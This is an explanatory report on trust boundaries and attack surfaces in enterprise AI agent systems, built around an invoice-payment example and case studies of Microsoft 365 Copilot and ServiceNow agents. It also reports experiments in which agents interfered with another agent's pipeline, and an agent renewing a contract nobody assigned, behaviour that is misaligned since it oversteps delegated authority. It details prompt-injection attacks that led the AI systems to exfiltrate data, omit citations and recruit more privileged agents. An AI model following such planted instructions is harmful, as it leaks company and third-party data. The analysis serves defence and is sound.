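# Trust boundaries and attack surfaces in enterprise systems of AI agents

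## How a company's agent system is built and where its trust boundaries lie

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or send money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools make changes rather than only look up information. Companies now connect agents to email, files, code and payments, and often to other agents.

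Once an agent can act, a company has to decide where its trust boundaries lie. A trust boundary is a point where data, a request or an identity passes between parts of a system that the company trusts to different degrees, and so needs a check. The attack surface is all the points through which an outsider can influence the system or take something from it. Both ideas are much older than language models and were developed for software that follows steps its developers wrote in advance. An agent works out its steps while it runs, partly from text that strangers wrote. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces sixty years of access-control design and finds that it assumed throughout that trusted code fixes the set of possible requests, which is not true of agents.

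The problem is most pressing in mission-critical applications, meaning systems whose failure or misuse stops an essential service or causes serious loss. A system that pays suppliers can be mission-critical, because a factory that cannot pay for parts will eventually stop production.

### Three agents and an invoice

Suppose a company uses three agents, called the reader, the matcher, and the payer, to pay its suppliers. The reader extracts the payee, amount, and bank account requested in suppliers' emails. The matcher compares those details with the company's purchase orders. The payer calls the payment service, which moves the money. This is a multi-agent workflow, a task divided among several agents that pass instructions and results to one another. Many such systems also have an orchestrator, a component that divides the task and assigns the parts to agents. This company has no orchestrator,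 and its agents run in a fixed order.

Its finance department lets the payer settle only invoices that match an order, and only into the account that the supplier register lists for that supplier. Any payment above €10,000 needs a person's approval.

A cardboard box maker emails an invoice for €8,200. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so the email crosses a trust boundary when the reader agent opens it. The agent has access to the mailbox through an OAuth grant, a standing permission that lets one online service act in a user's account at another. Someone in accounts approved the grant months ago. It covers every message, including old contracts, although the task needs only invoices.

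The reader also keeps a memory, a file of notes from earlier invoices that it consults when it reads later ones. The record of where a note came from is easily lost. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a real case in ChatGPT's app for macOS, where text in an untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the app's Memories feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. The app had let third-party text into a store that it treated as the user's own preferences.

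Next the reader sends the matcher a message that looks like a report from a colleague, though every fact in it came from the email. The matcher queries the order database, which returns more text for the model to read. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool is therefore both a resource to protect and a possible source of hostile content. Finally the matcher tells the payer to settle the invoice, and the payer presents its credential to the payment service. Each of these handovers is a delegation, in which one person or agent gives another agent a task and some authority to carry it out.

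Two kinds of protocol can carry this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an AI application to servers that offer tools and data. Agent-to-agent protocols such as A2A let independent agents find one another, hand over tasks and follow the results. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that reads the stock list over MCP and arranges an urgent ingredient order with suppliers' agents over A2A. The manager's agent does not see how a supplier's agent does its work, which is convenient but means it can check only the result.

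Another trust boundary lies between the company and the developers whose code it runs, and it is easy to miss because no invoice crosses it. An outside developer wrote the matcher's connection to the order database using someone else's library, which in turn uses another. That last library is a transitive dependency, meaning software or a supplier that a company relies on only because something else it uses relies on it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clawed and Dangerous* that MCP turns connecting tools into a supply-chain problem, since independent parties write and distribute MCP servers and can change them later.

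| Where the boundary lies | What crosses it | What needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to reader | Text from anyone who has the address | Whether any of it may count as an instruction |
| Reader's OAuth grant | The identity of an employee in accounts | Whether this task needs this mail |
| Agent to its memory | Notes based on earlier text | Who wrote the original |
| Reader to matcher, matcher to payer | Requests and results | Whether the sender may ask for this |
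| Order database to matcher | Records, returned as text | Whether the record is genuine and contains only data |
| Payer to payment service | A payment order and a credential | Whether this payment fits an approved invoice |
| Outside developers to the company | Code and descriptions of tools | Whether this is the version that someone reviewed |

### Drawn, configured and enforced

The finance department's rules can exist in several places, and some places give them much more force than others. A boundary is *drawn* when it appears in a document, a diagram or the agent's own instructions. It is *configured* when someone has set a software permission to express it. It is *enforced* when something outside the agent checks every attempt against the actual rule and blocks those that break it.

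MCP defines trust boundaries but relies on whoever builds the host (the application that runs the model and its connections) to enforce them. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) requires the host to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), from the July 2026 version, adds that a server should not see the whole conversation or see into other servers, and again makes the host responsible. Builders vary in how well they secure these connections. Wei and Xiong cite a measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, 40.55% of which exposed their tools without any authentication. Some of those servers may offer only public data, but the same study tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

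Configuration closes part of the gap, and it closes more when the permission fits the rule closely. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, where the platform will not stop an action, from organisational delegation, where somebody has assigned the work. Access control enforces the permission, but only process, review and convention uphold the assignment. The problem lies in actions that are permitted but not assigned. For example, the payer's credential works for every supplier in the register, although today's task concerns only one, a maker of cardboard boxes.

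Kanchi tested whether agents stay out of that gap voluntarily. Two agents running the same model each managed one software-release pipeline, with permissions that covered both. In the main experiment, on three models, no agent interfered with the other's pipeline when the interface did not list that action as an option, even though the tool for it was always available. When the interface listed the action and its payoff, and the agents were in competition, the three models interfered in 18, 48 and 52 of 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, declined in all 100 of their runs. The environments were simulated and deliberately tempting, so these results don't estimate how often agents interfere at work. They do suggest that a company relying on the model's restraint may get a different boundary whenever it changes the model or even just the list of actions shown to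 it. Kanchi considers it unachievable at scale to limit permissions to the individual task, a view that designs with single-task credentials are meant to disprove.

Restrictions also get lost between systems. Wei and Xiong describe a policy that allows one particular summary to go to Alice. The policy is turned into a credential that allows sending mail, and the final check is only that the credential is valid. Similarly, the invoice instruction "Pay these €8,200 into the account on file" becomes "may create payments", and the payment service checks that the token has not expired, but not whether the payment matches the original instruction.

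Even a correctly set permission can block one route to an outcome and leave another open. OpenCode, a coding agent, has a planning mode that stops its main agent from editing files in the usual way. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as reading a credentials file or deleting something outside the project, and worked out which of them each mode could produce. Planning mode and the ordinary building mode could both produce the same 537, because the main agent in planning mode kept its command line and could also hand work to other agents that had one. The planning mode of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, removes the command line and could produce only 76.

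Whether a boundary holds therefore depends on its enforcement point, the place where the rule is applied by something the agent can neither persuade nor change. A sentence in the payer's instructions does not qualify, because it is interpreted by the same model that an attacker might mislead. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off across six possible enforcement points. A check close to the model can use information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the resource is harder to avoid but often has access only to the identity of the credential holder. For example, the payment service can reliably refuse an account that is missing from the register, but it has no information about whether anyone ordered the boxes.

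### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software has ways to keep commands and data apart. When a visitor types a name into a web form, a well-built application sends the database a fixed command and passes the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as data. Processors can also block code from running in regions of memory marked as data.

Language models have no equivalent. The company's instructions to the reader and the supplier's email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. It processes a line in the email that addresses the agent in the same way as any other line. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that an agent reads, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Developers can put markers around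 the email to show that it is data, but the markers are also tokens, and the model may not give them the intended weight.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned security staff against treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. Separating commands from data fixed SQL injection, but such a fix may never exist for language models. David C prefers to view prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the post describes a language model as "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit what the model can do when it goes wrong.

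Model developers train their systems to rank the operator's instructions above text from elsewhere, and Surapani and colleagues accept that this training makes unauthorised actions less frequent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past these defences and conjectures that they always will. The conjecture could be wrong, because models may still improve a great deal. But even a low failure rate is limited comfort to the invoice company, because an attacker can send as many emails as they like.

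A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure defeats all of its security. Traditionally these are the hardware, the core of the operating system and the component that checks requests, all of which behave predictably. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agent systems build this base on language models, which can give different answers to the same input and cannot be proven to always apply a policy correctly.

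Researchers disagree on whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), along with the sandbox that runs tools, the store of secrets and the index of company documents. It also calls the model an untrusted code generator, which is somewhat inconsistent with including its weights. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) excludes the model, summarisers and classifiers, and includes only components that apply rules deterministically. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does the same. Its base consists of the operating system, the isolation around the agent, the policy, and a reference monitor, which is a component that checks every request and cannot be bypassed.

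This disagreement is partly about whether to describe what systems depend on today or what they ought to depend on. The invoice company can identify its trusted computing base by asking which failures would let money go to a stranger. If the rule about registered accounts exists only in the payer's instructions, the model is part of that base, whatever the architecture diagram shows. If the payment service applies the rule, the company no longer has to trust the model for that rule, but it still has to trust the service's check, the service's settings and the machine it runs on.

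The supplier register also needs protection, because the payment rule relies on it. If the agent that reads email may update bank details when a supplier writes to announce a new account, a stranger's email can change the register, and the payment service will then approve the wrong account. A reference monitor enforces the policy it has. Whether that policy captures what the company meant is a separate problem, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as open.

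### How far an agent can reach

The reader has no payment rights, and on an access list it looks harmless. What counts, however, is its effective reach: the union of the permissions of every agent that it can cause to act. Write P(b) for the permissions that agent b holds itself, and C(a) for the set of agents that agent a can set in motion, directly or through others, with a itself included. Then

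R(a) = ⋃ P(b), taken over every b in C(a).

The reader can read the mailbox, the matcher can read the orders, and the payer can create payments. Since the reader can prompt the matcher and the matcher can prompt the payer, R(reader) contains all three permissions.

A forged email can trigger a payment in two steps. First, the email leads the reader to report an invoice to the matcher as already approved. The matcher then takes the report as fact and tells the payer to settle the invoice. The payment service accepts the order because the payer's credential is valid, and it cannot detect that a stranger's email started the chain. Surapani and colleagues describe a closely related case, in which an agent that may only summarise invoices passes a request to a finance agent, but the read-only limit does not carry over.

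This is the confused deputy problem again, now between two agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a case in which an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. According to *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), agents may act on messages from other agents without verifying the sender's authority, so a forged message from a low-privilege agent can get a high-privilege agent to act. Proof of identity would not help much. Wei and Xiong note that A2A's signed agent cards, which describe an agent to its peers, establish who a peer claims to be but do not limit the authority that a delegating agent passes along.

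David C's post repeats the rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule works well for the invoice company's reader, the agent that handles strangers' emails, because it has no access to money. But the matcher processes the same strangers' words one message later, so the rule applies to it too. Privileges therefore have to depend on whose text an agent is processing, while most permission systems assign them by agent.

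The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that a receiving agent does whatever the sender asks. Experiments have begun to measure how often agents actually comply. A fixed check lowers the limit. For example, ordinary code, with no model involved, could look up the purchase order and refuse payment if there was none. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of delegation, including unconditional, conditional, and limited to a fixed number of steps. A step limit is less useful in this case because a genuine invoice passes through as many steps as a forged one, so a limit short enough to stop the fraud would also stop payment to the supplier.

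If a company has six agents that can all call one another, there are 6 × 5 = 30 directed links, each of which is a trust boundary. If one orchestrator manages five workers that communicate only with it, there are 5 × 2 = 10. With twenty agents, the counts are 380 and 38. Fewer links mean fewer places to check and log, but a worker can still reach any other worker in two steps through the orchestrator unless a check there blocks the request. If the orchestrator is itself a language model, an attacker who misleads it gains a direct link to every worker.

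Adding agents does not always add safeguards. The *AuthorityLens* study distinguishes authority replication, in which a new agent can do alone what an existing one could already do alone, from authority separation, in which the new agent's consent becomes necessary. A company replicates authority when it adds another payer with its own credential. In the approval modes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Chen and colleagues found that 279 of 597 achievable outcomes needed a second party, either the user or a reviewing model. In "Full Access" mode, the agent could bring about all 599 achievable outcomes by itself, so the mode added only two outcomes but removed the second party from 279. The invoice workflow may resemble separation on a diagram because it has three agents between the email and the money, but if the matcher and the payer act on what they receive without checking it, whoever wrote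 the email makes the only decision about the payment.

### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise*, offers three measures for comparing deployments. The *reachable surface* includes the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible after security controls have acted. It is a version of the general term blast radius, which means the harm still possible after controls have acted if a component fails or is taken over. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

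For the invoice workflow, the measures give quite different results depending on where the finance department's rules are implemented. The comparison below assumes that the payment service can enforce the account rule and the €10,000 threshold, and that the matcher still matches invoices to orders.

| Measure | Rules only in the agents' instructions | Account rule and threshold enforced by the payment service |
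|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface, starting from the reader | Mailbox, orders, payment service, any bank account | Mailbox, orders, payment service, registered accounts |
| Effective blast radius | Loss of whatever the company's account holds; exposure of the mailbox | False or duplicate payments to registered suppliers; exposure of the mailbox |
| Maximum completed effect | One large transfer to a stranger | A series of payments, each of up to €10,000, that no person sees |

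The exposure of the mailbox appears in both columns because no payment rule affects it. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that drafts replies to customers, noting that approval before sending does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent it from disclosing them by another permitted route. In the invoice company, some of the harm from this exposure would fall on the suppliers, whose contracts and bank details are in the mailbox and who had no say in whether an agent should read them.

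The risk in the last cell of the table is greater than the €10,000 threshold suggests, because the threshold limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. Wei and Xiong similarly point out that two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two in total. The company needs a cap on the total, and whatever enforces it must count payments across all the agents that can pay.

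An agent can also exceed its task while staying within payment limits. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent identifies that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask first, and conventional software would stop because its rules do not mention renewals. To stop the agent, the enforcement point would need information about the agent's task, which a payment service does not have if it receives only a valid credential and an acceptable amount.

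## Microsoft 365 Copilot: outside email and confidentiality labels

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails, files, internal sites and chats that the employee has permission to see, and adds whatever looks relevant to its context, the text that the model works from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Although only employees can ask Copilot questions, anyone can send an employee an email that the search may later return. Copilot therefore works on text that strangers can send, as the invoice company's reader does, but it has access to far more information.

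In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found that such an email could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker's server. Aim Labs published the flaw that June under the name EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked if the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot's search retrieved the email.

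Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that Aim Labs knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. The attack put at risk everything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any files or messages that the search had fetched.

### How EchoLeak passed each protection

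The first defense was Microsoft's injection filter, a classifier meant to detect emails with hidden instructions for the assistant and keep them from reaching Copilot's language model. It could work only if those emails looked different from ordinary ones. Aim Labs worded its email as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the filter let it through.

Better training might have helped the filter catch that email, but legitimate business email is also full of instructions. "Please send me the latest figures" is a normal request to a colleague but becomes a prompt injection if Copilot acts on it. A filter given only the text must predict what the model will do with it. A stricter filter would also keep many legitimate requests from Copilot, which people use to deal with their email. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections for training such filters are scarce,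 and considers detection very difficult but not impossible.

A persistent attacker has a decent chance of getting past even a good filter. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a wording that works once may well work again, which favours the attacker.

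The official record of the flaw, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, classifies EchoLeak as an injection error, in which software fails to neutralise "special elements" before passing text on. This classification fits poorly because the EchoLeak email consisted of ordinary sentences and needed no special elements to get past the filter.

As the next protection, Microsoft removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. A link can take data out of the company because a web address can carry extra text, which the receiving server records. The removal was meant to separate safe internal destinations from outside ones, but it depended on the code recognising every form of link that the chat window would display. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that has more than one way of writing a link, and Microsoft's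 code missed some of them.

The same gap in the removal code also let image addresses through. The browser fetches an image as soon as the answer appears, so the user doesn't have to click anything, as they would with a link.

At that point a third protection should have stopped the data. Web pages can carry a content security policy, which lists the places from which the browser may load content. Microsoft's list for images consisted mostly of its own services and was meant to exclude servers that anyone might run. This relied on requests to Microsoft addresses ending at Microsoft, but some of the listed services fetch pages from other addresses when asked. Aim Labs first found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, and then one in Teams that needed no such step. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams sent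 a request to the outside server with the data in the address.

Copilot also normally cites the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee, but the email included an instruction to leave the citation out, and Copilot followed it. Citations are useful to readers, but they are not a security control if the model can omit them on request.

None of these protections checked whether a stranger's email belonged in the answer. Retrieval selects text by relevance, over which the sender has considerable control. Aim Labs wrote a long email covering many common workplace topics, so that some part of it would match many different questions. Once the email was in the context, no control gave it a lower level of trust than the internal documents there. Copilot is again a confused deputy here, because untrusted text directs it to data outside that text. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope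 violation".

### Severity, the fix and known harm

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 on the standard 0-to-10 severity scale, which counts as critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, so customers had nothing to install. Its advisory of 11 June 2025, mirrored in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

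There is no reason to doubt this, but customers could hardly have checked it, because the employee's browser contacted only a Microsoft address and the answer did not cite the email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an even less visible case, ShadowLeak, in OpenAI's research agent for ChatGPT. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's own servers, so a customer's browser and device records might contain no trace of it.

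It is less clear what the repair changed. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, studied the case from public material and did not reproduce the attack. They report that Microsoft began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. Stripping the links closes a known gap in how link notation was handled. The added options help keep strangers' text out of the context that holds company data, though Copilot may then miss emails that the employee needed.

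Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their comparison of defences, they mark an internal-sources-only default as failing to stop the automatic leak. Both judgments can hold because their default still lets employees ask for outside content, as they would by requesting a summary of this morning's mail. They rate strict limits on where the browser may load content, and a person's approval before Copilot uses outside material, as more effective against the automatic leak. They ran no experiments, so these ratings are based on reasoning about the attack.

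### The label that Copilot Chat ignored

Customers can limit what Copilot reads by attaching a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email or file and setting a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that excludes items with that label from Copilot's processing. This configured boundary is fairly good in principle, because the decision depends on a label rather than on the model's judgment of the text.

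In early 2026 the boundary failed without any attacker when Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails that the policy should have excluded. Microsoft acknowledged in a notice to administrators, quoted by Windows Central, that both the label and the policy were in place. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the fault to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault appeared in the "work tab" of Copilot Chat, where employees ask about their company's material.

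Customers reported the problem on 21 January, according to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, which adds that the support portal of Britain's National Health Service reposted the notice. The fault may have begun earlier, though some accounts give 21 January as its start date. Microsoft posted on 10 February that a fix was rolling out, so the policy failed for at least some customers for about three weeks, and possibly longer.

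Affected companies received little warning. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), published on Office365ITPros, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, reports that its writer learned of the problem from a reader's comment, although the fault had affected the writer's own organisation. The fix had arrived by then, and the writer tested the policy by sending a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents, which is how the policy should work.

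Microsoft maintained that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, since Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions and these folders hold messages that the employee wrote. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) rightly objects that this misses the reason for using the labels. Microsoft addressed who may read a message, but the policy restricts which programs may process it. A company might forbid the processing because an employee could paste the summary into an unlabelled document, or because an attacker could try to extract anything Copilot reads by injecting instructions through an email.

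### Are these just ordinary bugs?

The label fault can fairly be described as an ordinary software error. An error broke a definite rule in two folders, and Microsoft's central fix restored it. Anyone can test the result with a labelled message. EchoLeak fits that description less clearly, although researchers reported it before any known attack and Microsoft also repaired it centrally.

Developers can also fix much of EchoLeak by restoring exact rules. They can handle every way of writing a link, or stop a Teams service from fetching arbitrary addresses. The injection filter has no exact rule to restore. Microsoft can train it on the wording that Aim Labs used, but that does not guarantee it will catch other wordings.

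Willison (2025), commenting on the disclosure, noted that a dozen other products had already suffered similar attacks. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Patches for Copilot have mostly removed particular ways to send data out. Copilot still has access to private data and outside text, because customers buy it to work with both. If this combination is the underlying problem, similar leaks should have appeared by other routes after the repair, and several did in 2026.

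| Flaw and date of disclosure | How the attacker's text got in | How data got out | What the employee had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Image address, through Teams | Ask Copilot a question |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Text inside a link to a Microsoft site | Web request, through Bing | Click the link |
| ChatMate, August 2026 | Document | Interactive channel to the attacker | Ask Copilot about the document |
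| ReLeak, December 2026, first chain | Email | Image address, through Bing | Ask Copilot a question |
| ReLeak, second chain | Email | Link in a file that Copilot saved | Ask Copilot a question |
| ReLeak, third chain | Email | Code that Copilot ran | Ask Copilot a question |

The security company Varonis found the SearchLeak vulnerability in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes it as a prompt injection combined with two conventional web flaws. One was a timing error in the code that cleans web content before display, and the other let an outsider make Bing, Microsoft's search engine, send a request on their behalf. Varonis called the vulnerability critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the National Vulnerability Database 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate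 Emails, MFA Codes*. The database rated the attack as needing no user action, but a user had to click a link, so Microsoft's lower score is easier to defend on that point. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, reported no known active exploitation.

ChatMate gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak, in which the attacker had to write every instruction in advance and hope that the context contained something valuable. Lahav (2026) reports in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that a malicious document opened a live channel into the employee's session. Through it the researchers could send Copilot a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next, which would let an outsider explore the company data the employee could access.

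The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs after the network company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click chains on 3 December 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection protections stopped none of them. Cato knew of no affected customers. It said that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak.

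EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak chains all exploited the assumption that Microsoft services on the list of approved image sources would not pass requests to outsiders, though the technical details may differ. Aim Labs had shown this to be false in EchoLeak, using Teams. The list that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing, which SearchLeak used to get data out in June 2026. The ReLeak chain, which Cato reported between 29 July and 20 August, used Bing again. A thorough response to EchoLeak would have checked every service on the list for this behaviour.

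The other two ReLeak chains used features that make Copilot more helpful. Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. The researchers had it save a file with a link that contained confidential data, and Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file and sent the data out. Copilot can also run short programs in a sandbox, an isolated area that was supposed to have no network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that this restriction was documented but failed. Microsoft rated this third flaw critical, at 8.6. A sandbox escape is an ordinary bug, but it matters more here because a stranger's email could cause the code to run.

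Each patch therefore helps, because closing an exit stops every attack that depends on it, however the attacker's text got in. But a new feature can open another exit, and finding exits may be getting easier. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that Cato used AI agents to probe Copilot for weaknesses and refine its attacks, and attackers can do the same.

Repairs also take time. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November. Given the reporting dates, the Bing flaw stayed open for 87 to 109 days after Microsoft learned of it. Customers could not install a fix sooner because the software runs on Microsoft's servers, and most would not have known they needed one. The people whose details were in those mailboxes, such as a company's clients or job applicants, had even less control over when the flaws were fixed.

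Customers can still limit the data that a successful attack would reach. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT advised administrators to reassess who has access to which data in Microsoft 365, which helps however an attacker words the instructions or gets the data out. Excluding confidential items from Copilot serves the same purpose, so the label fault is more serious than it looked in February. For at least three weeks, a company that had taken this precaution may have had less protection than its settings showed. There is no report that anyone exploited the gap. A company that relies on the exclusion should repeat the "Project Bunny" test regularly, with a labelled message in every folder that Copilot can search, because a test confined to the inbox would have missed this fault.

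## ServiceNow: agents that could call on more powerful agents

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that large organisations use to handle requests, such as tickets from an employee with a broken laptop, a new hire who needs an account or a customer with a complaint. Each company has its own copy of the platform, called an instance, with its own records and access rules. SecurityBrief reports that 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow. According to CDO Magazine's *We Must Frame Our Work Around the Value It Creates* (2025), the platform runs mission-critical operations for most of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

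Stratechery's *An Interview with ServiceNow Chairman and CEO Bill McDermott* notes that a company could in theory run every department on ServiceNow's single data store, which makes the platform well suited to AI agents. The single data store also makes an administrator's account very valuable, because whoever holds it may be able to read staff and customer records, create accounts and change other people's permissions.

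In June 2026, an unidentified attacker used a ServiceNow flaw to enter some customers' instances, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Releases Security Update After Vulnerability Used to Access Customer Instances* (2026). That flaw is unrelated to the two findings below. In August, the company fixed three more flaws of maximum severity, which Arghire (2026) describes in *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*.

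Microsoft 365 Copilot reads outside text and company data in one context. ServiceNow's AI features, sold as Now Assist, include many separate agents, and the one that reads outside text may have very few tools. Having so few tools would limit the damage if that agent could not call on other agents.

### A planted ticket and two agents

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published research by Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, on how Now Assist agents find one another. The agents can share a task even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. This depends on three settings, all of which allowed it by default. The language model had to support discovery, as both available models did. The agents had to be on the same team, and ServiceNow put them on one automatically when a company deployed them to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be "discoverable",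 as published agents were by default.

Two background components then act as an orchestrator. One manages the task and assigns its parts, and the other searches the team for the most suitable agent. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, don't know these components exist.

Costello tested the arrangement with two agents that ServiceNow supplied. One read and summarised IT tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and similar records. Both ran in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, Costello filed a ticket and wrote an instruction in its description to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, with another agent's help if necessary.

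When the administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, it called on the Record Management agent, which copied the confidential text into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it. AppOmni calls this a second-order prompt injection, because the instruction was stored in a record until somebody else's agent read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

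| Step | Whose authority applied | Who wanted it done |
|---|---|---|
| The user files a ticket | The user's | The user |
| The first agent reads the ticket | The administrator's | The administrator |
| The first agent recruits the Record Management agent | The administrator's, within the shared team | The user |
| The Record Management agent reads the confidential ticket | The administrator's | The user |
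| It copies the text into the user's ticket | The administrator's | The user |
| The user opens their own ticket | The user's | The user |

The agents were confused deputies. They were acting as the administrator, who was allowed to read the confidential ticket, so the platform's access checks worked correctly when they let the agents through.

Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the second was more powerful only in its tools, which could use those rights on more records. In the reach formula for the invoice company, each agent had fixed permissions. Here the permissions come from whoever starts the task, so the same ticket-reading agent can reach much further for an administrator than for a junior clerk. An attacker has to wait for someone with enough rights to process the ticket, but the wait is short at a help desk, where privileged staff handle other people's tickets as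 part of their job.

In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records out of an instance with outgoing email enabled. These were demonstrations, with no count of how often the attack failed. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding, because on 19 November it announced a product for blocking such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so the two companies disagreed mainly about what to call it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

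### When is a documented default a vulnerability?

ServiceNow answered that the system worked as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as calling the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under the default options.

ServiceNow has a reasonable case for its design. ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* states that agents act as the logged-in user, which keeps an agent from giving its user access that the user lacks. Discovery lets agents finish requests that nobody designed a workflow for. Customers could change all the settings involved. The attack needed both discovery, which is on by default, and tools that run without a person's approval. The setting that forces every tool to run that way is off by default.

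The customer had an access rule that stopped the ordinary user from reading the confidential ticket, but the agents delivered its contents anyway. A default that lets someone get around a restriction the customer has set is a vulnerability in that customer's system, even if every component behaves as its developers intended. Documentation changes this only if customers can learn from it, before any harm, that their restriction no longer holds. ServiceNow clarified the risk after AppOmni's report, and customers often didn't notice that their agents were being grouped automatically.

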